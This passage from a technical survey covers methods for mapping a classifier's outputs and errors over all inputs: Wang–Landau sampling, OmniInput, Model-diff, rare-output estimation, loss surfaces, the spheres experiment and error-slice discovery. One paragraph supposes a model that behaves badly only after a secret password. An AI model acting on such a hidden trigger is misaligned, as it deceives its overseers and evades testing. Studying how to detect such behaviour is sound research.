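Each visit to a bin raises its S and makes a return less likely, so the search moves on to outputs it has rarely produced. Suppose one bin holds 1,000 times as many inputs as another. Random changes lead into the large bin far more often, and the search visits both bins equally often only when the large bin's S is higher by about ln 1,000, or 6.9. The program then accepts only one in 1,000 of the proposed moves from the small bin to the large one. The difference in S therefore estimates how much larger one bin is than the other.

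The method gives only relative sizes, but the total number of possible inputs is known, which fixes the scale.

The evenness of the visits is also used to check progress. *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models* states that once the histogram of visits is flat, the accuracy is proportional to δ. *Understanding and Improving the Wang-Landau Algorithm* proves that the method converges, assuming enough steps between successive records to make them independent. However, *Optimal Modification Factor and Convergence of the Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2008) argues that flatness is not a good indicator of convergence, because some fluctuation in the visits is normal in this method.

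### Steering the search with gradients

Changing random pixels works badly for a trained image classifier because changing a noise image this way nearly always produces another noise image. When Liu and colleagues ran the original method on a digit classifier, it took 60 million steps over about ten days and covered only logits from −55 to −53.

Their gradient-based version chooses the changes more cleverly. It smooths the running estimate S so that it has a slope, then uses the chain rule to calculate how changing each pixel would affect it:

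∇(−S(f(x))) = −S′(f(x)) · ∇f(x).

The program is more likely to propose changes that lead towards outputs with a low S. Since it now prefers some moves, the acceptance rule needs a correction:

A = min(1, exp(S(x) − S(x′)) · q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)),

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Without the correction, the program would overcount the outputs towards which the gradient steers it.

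Liu and colleagues divided the logit range from −300 to 100 into 400 equal bins. They considered the visits flat when the most and least visited bins differed by less than the average number of visits per bin. This standard is loose, because one bin could have nearly three times as many visits as another and the visits would still count as flat.

### What the sampler found

Liu and colleagues first tested the sampler on the toy problem with 2²⁵ black-and-white images, for which they had run every image through the network. The sampled output distribution matched the exact one almost exactly. The network had a test accuracy of 99.7%, but its output distribution over all possible images had a single broad peak around a logit of −5, whereas a histogram of test outputs has one peak for each digit. The network therefore assigned most of the possible images to the digit 0.

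Liu and colleagues then trained a convolutional network to distinguish 0s from 1s in ordinary 28 by 28 MNIST images, with 97.8% test accuracy. The test images had logits between −20 and 12, but the most common logit over all possible images was about −55. A logit of −55 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ that the image is a 1, so the network classified typical static as a 0 with almost complete confidence. They suggest this is because static is slightly closer in pixel values to the 0s (an average distance of 0.312) than to the 1s (0.324), but they call for more rigorous tests.

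The sampler estimated that images with a logit of −20 were e²⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than those with a logit near −55, and that images with a logit of 18 were e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer. The second estimate must be far off. There are only 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, and the sampler did find images with a logit of 18, so they can be at most e⁴³⁴⁷ times rarer than any others.

The numbers come from the fifth round of refinement, and incomplete convergence could explain the error. The toy problem could not have revealed the error because it never involved such extreme ratios. It has only 2²⁵ images, so no output can be more than about e¹⁷ times rarer than another. The overall finding that the network's typical outputs differ from its outputs on digits does not depend on the exact factors.

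The sampler also collects example images for each output. Liu and colleagues grouped the logits in steps of five and took 200 images per group, with 50,000 pixel changes between images. They inspected the groups with very high and very low logits and found no recognisable digits. Real digits produce logits in part of this range, but meaningless images far outnumber them. As the logit rose, more of the images had a black background, which suggests that the network relied heavily on the background to recognise a 1.

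The results for ResNet-18, a larger network with 100% test accuracy, are less certain. In the first round, the sampler covered logits from about −220 to −33, then reached a sharp drop in the number of images. Liu and colleagues restarted it between −30 and 20 to reach the outputs that real digits produce. The sampler was still converging when they reported the results, so they drew no conclusions about how common each output was. They also have no proof that the gradient-based version converges, although separate proofs exist for the two methods it combines.

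### Adding human labels

An output distribution doesn't show whether the outputs are correct, so *OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds human scores. For a target class, such as the digit 1, the sampler gives the share of inputs, P(z), that fall in each output bin, along with some example images from that bin. People score each example from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the class, and r(z) is the average score in a bin.

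If the network assigns an image to the target class whenever its logit is at least λ, two measures follow:

precision = (sum of r(z)P(z) over z ≥ λ) / (sum of P(z) over z ≥ λ)

recall = (sum of r(z)P(z) over z ≥ λ) / (share of all inputs that belong to the class).

Precision is the share of the network's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the true members of the class that it finds. Nobody knows how many of the possible images are 1s, so OmniInput leaves out the denominator of recall. Networks can still be compared, because the denominator is the same for all of them.

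In the two-input example, the correct rule can replace the human labels:

| Threshold λ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 56% |

Raising the threshold removes all the mistakes but also loses almost half of the true members of class 1.

For MNIST, OmniInput separated networks that ordinary tests could not rank consistently. When the negative test images were handwritten 0s, a ResNet trained to generate images of 1s came third out of four networks. It came first when the negative images came from any of four other data sets. Over all possible images, the results were:

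| Network | Test accuracy | Result over all images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained with noise added to its images | 99.95% | Probably the best, with relatively high precision and recall |
| Fully connected network | 99.95% | Second best |
| ResNet trained to generate 1s | Not given | Fairly good precision, low recall |
| Convolutional network | 97.87% | Almost no precision |

The example images with high logits for the ResNet trained with noise looked like noisy 1s. Those for the convolutional network again tended to have black backgrounds, while the fully connected network seemed to classify a 0 with black and white reversed as a 1. That is a strange rule for the second-best network, and it makes the precision scores harder to trust, because a dark stroke down the middle of a reversed 0 might look like a 1 to some people. The labels did vary between the three people who scored the same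 images.

OmniInput needs little labelling. For the fully connected network, the results stabilized with 40 to 50 labels in each of 40 bins, or about 2,000 in total, compared with 60,000 labelled training images in MNIST. But small samples can miss rare digits. If none of 50 images from a bin shows a digit, up to about 6% of the bin could still be digits at the usual 95% confidence level.

This matters most for recall. One bin may hold e²⁰⁰⁰ times as many images as another, so a bin in which digits are far too rare to appear among 50 examples could still contain most of the digits that the network recognises. These differences in size also make precision depend almost entirely on the labels in the largest bin above the threshold, because that bin contributes nearly everything to both sums.

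Liu and colleagues tried to replace the human labels with the Fréchet inception distance, an automatic score for generated images where lower is better. Images that people rated 0.9 out of 1 scored 360, and images that people rated 0 scored slightly better, at 346.

OmniInput found similar problems outside MNIST. A ResNet that separated aeroplanes from cars with 93.34% test accuracy had almost no precision over all possible images. Liu and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise positive film reviews with 91% test accuracy. When they sampled texts of 66 tokens, the high-scoring ones contained positive keywords but no sensible grammar, so the model's precision was very low or zero. Texts of ten tokens were not understandable either.

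### Should static count?

One objection to these results is that nearly all possible inputs are noise. Nobody will use DistilBERT to classify random lists of words, so its precision on them reveals little about its performance on reviews. These classifiers also were not trained to recognise noise, and a network that can output only "0" or "1" must give static one of those labels.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), whose first author also led the work on OmniInput, accept part of this objection in *Model-diff*, writing that most token sequences are random and therefore not useful for analysis. Uniform weighting also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If two models tokenize text differently, weighting all token sequences equally produces two different distributions over texts.

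The case for uniform weighting is that weighting by the data hides unexpected inputs, because a test set contains only what somebody thought to collect. OmniInput gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera meets a noise-like pattern that an attacker designed to interfere with stop sign recognition. Wu and Hilton add that a model may process many more inputs in use than in training, and that inputs extremely rare in training can become common later, especially if someone chooses them deliberately.

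However, weighting all inputs equally also hides unexpected inputs, because static outnumbers photographs altered to fool a network as heavily as it outnumbers ordinary ones. The Wang–Landau method helps to reveal strange behaviour because it samples every output about equally often, which led it to the meaningless images with high scores. Within each output bin, its samples are still mainly the most numerous kind of image. The black backgrounds are therefore useful evidence about what the convolutional network responds to, but the share of images with each logit has little bearing on the network's ordinary use.

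An error rate over the data distribution is the better guide to everyday performance, but analyzing unexpected inputs requires a wider distribution, preferably one that isn't mostly noise.

### Comparing two language models

*Model-diff* uses the language models themselves to narrow the input space. It measures each text by its negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model gives the text a high probability. Random tokens have high values and meaningless repetition has the lowest, so Liu and colleagues choose a low range that excludes the very lowest values and weight every text in it equally.

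To compare models A and B, the program samples texts in A's range and calculates the difference between the two models' negative log-likelihoods for each text. It then does the same for texts in B's range. The sampling method selects high-probability texts more often, so the program reweights the results to correct for this.

The two samples need a common scale, because one range may contain far more texts than the other. Texts that lie in both ranges provide that scale. Suppose 80 of 100 texts from A's range also lie in B's range, and 200 of 300 texts from B's range also lie in A's. The shared texts then make up 4/5 of A's range and 2/3 of B's, so the ratio of texts in A's range to texts in B's is 5 to 6.

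Liu and colleagues checked the method on eight-digit sequences. There are 10⁸ of these, few enough to run them all. They trained two small models to produce sequences whose digits add up to a multiple of 30. The sampled counts for the four kinds of agreement and disagreement were in the ratio 1.00 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75, close to the true ratio of 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73.

The table shows the results for real models. "Lower" means the other model gave the text a lower probability, and all counts are relative to the first column of numbers.

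| Models A and B | Tokens | A's texts, B lower | A's texts, B higher | B's texts, A higher | B's texts, A lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama and Llama 2 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

Each model gave a lower probability to nearly all of the texts from the other's range. This is partly a result of the selection, since each model's texts are in the sample because that model gave them a high probability. The total number of texts in each range is more informative. At 100 tokens, the medium GPT-2 had about 30 times as many as the small one, but at 25 tokens the totals were almost equal.

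Liu and colleagues also compared the small GPT-2 with a copy to which they had added slight random noise. The original gave higher probabilities than the copy did to nearly all of the texts from both models. This was expected for the original's own texts, but separately trained models did not do this for each other's texts. The difference could help detect a stolen model disguised with noise. The experiment did not cover further training, which might disguise a model in other ways.

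### Estimating very small probabilities

Another approach is to choose a wide distribution of inputs and estimate the probability of one rare output, which Wu and Hilton call *low probability estimation*. They suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in use. A dangerous output could then have a tiny probability.

The experiments tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would have the largest logit. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. Running more than four billion inputs through each model gave the true probabilities, and the tokens selected for testing had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the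 model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a new distribution q, under which the rare output is more common, and correct for the change:

probability under p = average over inputs x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the output occurs, and 0 otherwise].

In the two-input example, only about one input in 400 scores above 0.99, and all of them have x₁ above 0.99. A program could therefore draw points only from that strip, which is 1/200 of the square, and multiply the fraction that score above 0.99 by 1/200. About half of the draws do, so 100 draws give the probability to within about 10%. Plain sampling would need around 40,000 draws for the same accuracy.

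For language models, finding a good sampling distribution q is the hard part. One of Wu and Hilton's methods adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately, using gradients to favour tokens that raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can also favour combinations of tokens, such as two matching tokens at the end.

Both methods need to find inputs that produce the output. *Activation extrapolation* avoids this by studying the values inside the model. Its main version runs the model on ordinary random inputs and splits each list of values in the last hidden layer into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into over four billion artificial ones. Finally, it calculates how many of these would produce the target token.

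Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. Its position-by-position method did better on smaller models, and its random walk did better on larger ones. Activation extrapolation came next, ahead of plain sampling. A simpler version of activation extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

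Wu and Hilton nevertheless consider activation extrapolation worth developing, because the inputs that produce some rare outputs are too hard to find. Suppose a model calculates a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Searching for examples would also fail if a model behaved badly only after receiving a secret password.

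The experiments are far from this use. Tokens in real text are not independent, and a single unwanted token would be easy to filter out. Harmful behaviour would more likely involve a long sequence of outputs, which these experiments did not test.

### Estimates without samples

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict a network's behaviour from its weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of doing this better than random sampling. In principle, such a method could estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure even if ARC had never seen one.

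Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached this goal for a special case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method calculates the average output of an MLP (a fully connected network) over normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through the network.

In the two-input example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, no longer limited to the square. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are also normal, with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of ReLU(t) for a normal t with mean 0 and variance σ² is σ/√(2π), which here is about 0.564, so the average score is 2 × 0.564 − 1, or about 0.128. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.001, would take more than a million inputs.

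The calculation is no longer exact with more layers, because values that have passed through a ReLU are not normally distributed. Wu and colleagues describe each layer's distribution by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the units, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it.

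The program starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them layer by layer, up to a chosen order K:

- At a table of weights W, the update is exact. The averages m become Wm, the covariances C become WCWᵀ, and higher orders follow the same pattern.
- At an activation, the program replaces the function with a series of polynomials and keeps only the most important terms. This step introduces the error.

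At the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimated average outputs. The method also needs adjustments for cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, since these don't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues left out these adjustments, the error stayed the same at every width. With them, the mean squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

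The main theorem concerns networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activations. To reach a typical error of ε, the best version of the method takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The new method is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant, when the network is wide enough and ε is no larger than about 1/n. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, so it doesn't cover every individual network.

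Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 showed gains at realistic sizes, at least in the number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the program tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The errors build up with depth, though wider networks should restore the advantage. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the programs often take more wall-clock time than sampling, because nobody has yet optimised them for the hardware.

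The gains were greater for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last layer of a network would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling becomes worse than guessing zero when the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. The new method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it was better than every alternative they tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

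These numbers are estimates, unlike the guaranteed bounds from verification programs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares such estimates to a mathematician's prediction of how many primes lie in a range of huge numbers. The prediction can be very reliable without a proof, but a pattern that nobody has noticed could make it wrong.

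Training creates this kind of pattern. In a wide network with random weights, the values in each layer are close to normally distributed, and a few low-order cumulants capture most of the deviation. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can matter much more, and there are too many to track. ARC describes random networks as only the "base case" of the problem, and suspects that the program will need extra information about which cumulants to follow, updated at every training step.

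The restriction to normally distributed inputs matters just as much for explaining a classifier, because an image made of independent normal numbers is another kind of static. The method can be adapted to some other distributions, but only if a formula describes them, and no known formula describes photographs or ordinary text.

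## Where the classifier is wrong: the error function over inputs

To map a classifier's errors, researchers need a correct answer for every input. Some inputs, such as static, may have none, and nobody has labelled most of the others. Some researchers therefore invent problems in which a formula gives the answer. Others ask people to label examples, as OmniInput does to estimate precision and recall. Researchers may also assume that a tiny change to an image leaves its label the same, or use a second model to guess the labels. Any mistakes in these answers make the map less accurate.

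In the two-input example, the network's errors fill the two triangles where it predicts class 1 although x₁ is below 1/2. One has corners at (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1), and the other is its mirror image at the bottom of the square. Each has an area of 1/8, so together they cover 1/4 of the square.

Neither triangle extends into the band where x₂ is between −1/2 and 1/2, so a test set drawn from that band would reveal no errors, however large it was.

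The error function can also show how wrong the network is. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. With two classes, this loss is above ln 2, or about 0.69, exactly where the network is wrong. In the example, the loss peaks at about 0.97 at the corners (1/2, 1) and (1/2, −1), where the network gives the wrong class a probability of 62%.

### The loss around one image

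To draw the loss around an image x, a program picks two directions α and β in input space, each a list of pixel changes, and calculates

V(i, j) = F(θ, x + iα + jβ)

for a grid of steps i and j. F is the loss and θ stands for the weights, which stay fixed. The program uses the label of x for the whole grid. This is safe for small steps, but not for large ones. A path through the connected "goose" region can end at a picture of a terrier, where "goose" is no longer the correct answer.

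Yu and colleagues drew such surfaces for two ResNets, both about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 photographs. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, accuracy fell to 0% for the normally trained network and to 44.71% for the adversarially trained one. Around a test image, the first network's loss was low only in a small area and rose steeply outside it. The second network's loss stayed low over a much wider area.

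The loss landscape over the weights did not show this difference. To plot it, a program keeps the images fixed, moves the weights in two directions and averages the loss over many images. Both networks had wide, flat loss surfaces. Since both did well on ordinary images, averaging over those images revealed little about the loss on inputs close to them.

Li and colleagues describe another problem with plots over weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged. However, a step of a given size now has less effect in the first layer and more in the second, so the plot changes. In one experiment, a network trained on small batches of images seemed to have a flatter surface than one trained on large batches. Adding weight decay reversed this, although small batches gave the lower test error both times.

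Li and colleagues corrected the problem by scaling each random direction to match the size of the network's filters. After this correction, networks with flatter surfaces tended to have lower test error. The landscape over weights can therefore give information about ordinary accuracy, even though it did not distinguish Yu and colleagues' two networks.

A plot over inputs needs no such correction, because two networks that compute the same function have the same plot. But the plot does depend on the directions along which it is drawn. When Yu and colleagues moved an image in a random direction, the normally trained network kept classifying it correctly over a long distance. When they moved it in the direction of an attack, the network could misclassify it after a change of no more than one brightness level. A surface drawn along two random directions can therefore show no errors even when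 some are very close to the image.

The loss also hides differences between confident predictions. Suppose a network has ten classes and the nine wrong ones have equal logits. If the correct logit is 5 higher than the others, the loss is about 0.06, and if it is 8 higher, the loss is about 0.003. Both look like zero on a plot. Yu and colleagues therefore plotted the margin instead:

L(x) = (logit of the correct class) − (largest other logit).

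The margin is positive on inputs the network classifies correctly and negative on inputs it misclassifies, so the boundary of the error set is where the margin is zero.

### Flattening the surface

For a smooth network, a small change δ to the image changes the margin by roughly

Jδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where J lists the margin's slopes and H its second derivatives. The prediction survives as long as the margin falls by less than its starting value, so small slopes and little curvature should protect it. On 100 MNIST images, the absolute slopes added up to about 50 on average for an adversarially trained network and about 500 for a normal one.

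Yu and colleagues then tested whether reducing the slopes of the margin would make a network more robust. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on these slopes, without showing it any adversarial examples. The table gives the network's accuracy under an attack that takes ten small steps to raise the loss.

| Training | Unaltered images | Changes up to 3 levels | Up to 6 levels | Up to 9 levels |
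|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on slopes | 84.2% | 54.6% | 29.5% | 20.3% |
| Strong adversarial training | 79.4% | 64.2% | 49.3% | 41.1% |

The penalty helped most against small changes, as expected, because it relies on an approximation that holds only near the image. The attacks in these tests follow gradients, which the penalty shrinks, so some errors may still be there but be harder to find.

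A flat surface is harder to interpret when the loss measures something other than classification. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, studied attacks on saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. These attacks alter an image slightly to make its saliency map resemble a different image's, while keeping the prediction the same. The loss is the squared distance between the two maps. Chen and colleagues count the network's explanations as robust if this distance is still large after the attack.

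Earlier work had suggested that networks with robust classifications also have robust explanations. Chen and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that made the explanation loss either flatter or sharper around each image. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with distances in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Training | Accuracy under an ordinary attack | Distance before explanation attack | Distance after |
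|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 |
| With a flatter explanation loss | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| With a sharper explanation loss | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 |

Flattening the surface reduced explanation robustness by this measure and left classification robustness about the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly correlated.

The attack removed about 32% of the initial distance with ordinary adversarial training, 33% with the flatter surface and 48% with the sharper one. By this relative measure, flattening made almost no difference and sharpening made the explanations easier to manipulate. The flattening term may simply shrink all the saliency maps, which brings any two of them closer together. Chen and colleagues suspect that explanation robustness depends on the initial distance.

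Flattening the loss surface also changed classification robustness in some tests. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy under attack from 74% to 87% for a small convolutional network but lowered it from 67% to 57% for ResNet-18. The experiments are good evidence that a flat loss surface does not guarantee robust explanations, but weaker evidence that explanation robustness and classification robustness are independent.

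### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

A local map covers only the inputs near one image. Relating the whole error set to typical inputs requires knowing the data distribution and the correct answer for every input in it, so Gilmer and colleagues used two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each sphere is one class, and all points on it are equally likely.

The network that made no errors on 20 million random points had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and had been trained on 50 million points. To find its errors, Gilmer and colleagues started from a random point, moved it in small steps that raised the loss, and returned it to its sphere after each step. The correct class therefore never changed, and every error they found was on an input that could have come from the data distribution.

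The nearest error that the search found was, on average, 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart, so nearly every point was much closer to an error than to any other point in a large sample.

On a random slice through the centre of the spheres, the boundary ran entirely between the two spheres. But on a slice through the centre and two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice cut the outer sphere. Such slices are so rare that none appeared in random testing.

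A simpler network helps to explain how errors can be both rare and close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, given by

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network assigns a point to the inner sphere when the sum is below 1. It is right everywhere on both spheres only if every α is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

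The length of a random point on the inner sphere is spread over all 500 directions, so the sum is close to the average of the α's. If this average is about 0.8, the network classifies almost every random point correctly, even if many α's are far too large or too small. But if one α is 1.2, a point that lies entirely along that direction has a sum of 1.2, and the network wrongly assigns it to the outer sphere. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, well over half of its α's were outside the permitted range, yet its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion.

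### Why small error sets are close

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far errors can be from typical points. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal number stays below with probability p. The limit holds for any classifier, whatever its design.

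The proof uses an older result that, of all error sets of a given size on a sphere, the one farthest from typical points is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere therefore begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10. Since most points lie near the equator, they are also close to the cap.

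Reducing the error rate only slowly increases the distance between typical points and errors. Increasing that distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and measured the error rate and the distance during training. In all of them, the errors were nearly as far from typical points as the error rate allowed. For this problem, errors can therefore be much farther away only if there are far fewer of them.

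The theorem does not imply that errors are unavoidable. The ellipsoid network made none after training on 50 million points, because all its α's ended up in the permitted range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different way to classify the spheres robustly, using features built from links between nearby points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 (1.41) apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking all pairs closer than a threshold just above √2 therefore connects the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points isolated.

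### From spheres to real images

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to other classifiers on spheres, proving bounds that do not depend on the shape of the boundary between classes. If one class's region is not too small, nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to that region.

Real images are not evenly spread over a sphere, which weakens the limit. Gilmer and colleagues showed this for MNIST by constructing an imaginary classifier whose errors all lay beyond a flat boundary, placed across a direction in which the digits vary a lot. This error region contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to it was 6.59. A real convolutional network misclassified only 0.7% of images, but the average distance to its nearest error was 1.3, about a fifth as far.

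The shape of the MNIST data therefore allows a classifier's errors to be farther from typical images without being fewer. On CIFAR-10, for example, Yu and colleagues' two ResNets had similar accuracy on ordinary images but very different accuracy under attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes real data as possibly closer to a structured manifold than to a uniform sphere. It is still unknown how much of the vulnerability of image classifiers comes from geometry alone.

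### Grouping errors by what they have in common

The spheres contain errors that random tests almost never find. Many practical failures are more common and affect a recognisable kind of input. For example, some networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These networks often miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet and most need the diagnosis.

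Researchers call such a group of inputs an *error slice* or a *blindspot*. The term "failure group" avoids confusion with a slice that is a plane cut through input space. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) looks for attributes, such as the angle of an X-ray, that make the error rate within a class far higher for images with the attribute than for images without it.

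If someone has already recorded the relevant attribute, finding the group takes only a table of error rates. The harder case is when nobody has. Most methods then follow four steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images that it did not train on, since it may make almost no mistakes on its training images.
2. Convert each image into a list of features, using a hidden layer of the classifier or a separate network.
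3. Look for groups of images that have similar features and a high error rate.
4. Have a person or a language model describe what the images in each group have in common.

*The Spotlight* (2021) searches the classifier's own features for a dense region where the loss is high. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use features from networks such as CLIP, which learned to place images close to matching captions. Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of several groups, and fits the groups by making the following product as large as possible when added over groups and combined over images:

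P(group) × P(features | group) × P(correct class | group)^γ × P(predicted class | group)^γ.

The last two terms favour groups whose inputs share the same kind of mistake, such as cats that the network classifies as dogs. Raising γ gives the mistakes more weight relative to the features. To describe a group, Domino subtracts the average features of its most common class from the group's own average, then picks the phrase whose features best match the difference.

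### How often these methods succeed

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings with known failure groups in photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings the group was rare in the training data, and in others it had many wrong labels or broke a pattern that the network could rely on elsewhere. Domino correctly identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the right name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the cause of the failure.

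Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, measured how many of a network's failure groups each blindspot discovery method found. They first made artificial images of coloured shapes and gave wrong training labels to chosen groups, such as all images with both a square and a circle. This let them check that the trained network failed on those groups and almost nowhere else. They then used the same mislabelling to plant failures in networks trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

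| Method | Failure groups found in artificial images | Failure groups found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, reduces the classifier's features to two dimensions before grouping the images, a step similar to the projections behind decision maps. All the methods did worse on photographs than on artificial images, even though Plumb and colleagues used looser criteria for the photographs. To count as found, a failure group had to be 80% covered in the artificial images but only 50% covered in the photographs.

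All the methods also found a smaller share of the groups when a network had several, often because they merged two into one. Most had more trouble finding narrow groups, such as "elephants with people", than broad ones, such as "zebras".

Plumb and colleagues point out that the error rate inside a discovered group can be misleading. Suppose a network is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. If a method selects only the other 10%, the network misclassifies every image in the group, and a user might conclude that it always fails on zebras with people. A better check is to collect new images that match the group's description and measure the error rate on those.

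Newer methods do better on planted failures. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each image to its nearest neighbours in a feature space and look for a group with both high losses and many links inside it. Their program, MCSD, gives image i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

(sum of wᵢ × lossᵢ) + λ × (sum of wᵢwⱼ over linked pairs i and j),

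while keeping the total weight below a chosen limit. The number λ sets the importance of similarity. On a benchmark from the Domino project, they measured how many of the ten images most strongly assigned to a group belonged to the planted failure group:

| Method | Misleading pattern | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
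| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

PlaneSpot came last on this benchmark, although it had come first in Plumb and colleagues' tests. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on which failures are tested and how success is measured.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) study concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "medium size" or "dark skin", and then use only those concepts to choose a class. CB-SLICE groups these models' errors by the concepts behind them. The paper reports that on four data sets, 78% to 100% of its top ten images belonged to the planted group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models.

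CB-SLICE also found a failure that nobody had planted. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, the network consistently mistook some 3s on the right for 2s, so it answered 5 instead of 6. The method requires a concept bottleneck model and good concept labels, so it cannot be applied directly to an ordinary classifier. It also cannot describe a failure that depends on a concept missing from the list.

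Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, so *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark of real failures that experts identified in several object detectors, which locate objects within images. Even a method that found every known failure could miss unknown ones. *The Spotlight* acknowledges that its method can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that there are none, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could create a false sense of security.

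### What a test without errors proves

Random testing can limit the total error rate, even if it cannot rule out errors. If a network is wrong on a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent test inputs contain no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability that n independent tests find no errors is 5% when the error rate p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If n tests find no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Three thousand tests without an error give a limit of 0.1%, and showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion error-free tests.

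For the 20 million points in the spheres experiment, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 1 in 6.7 million. Gilmer and colleagues describe the error rate as less than 1 in 10 million, but their test supports that claim at only about 86% confidence.

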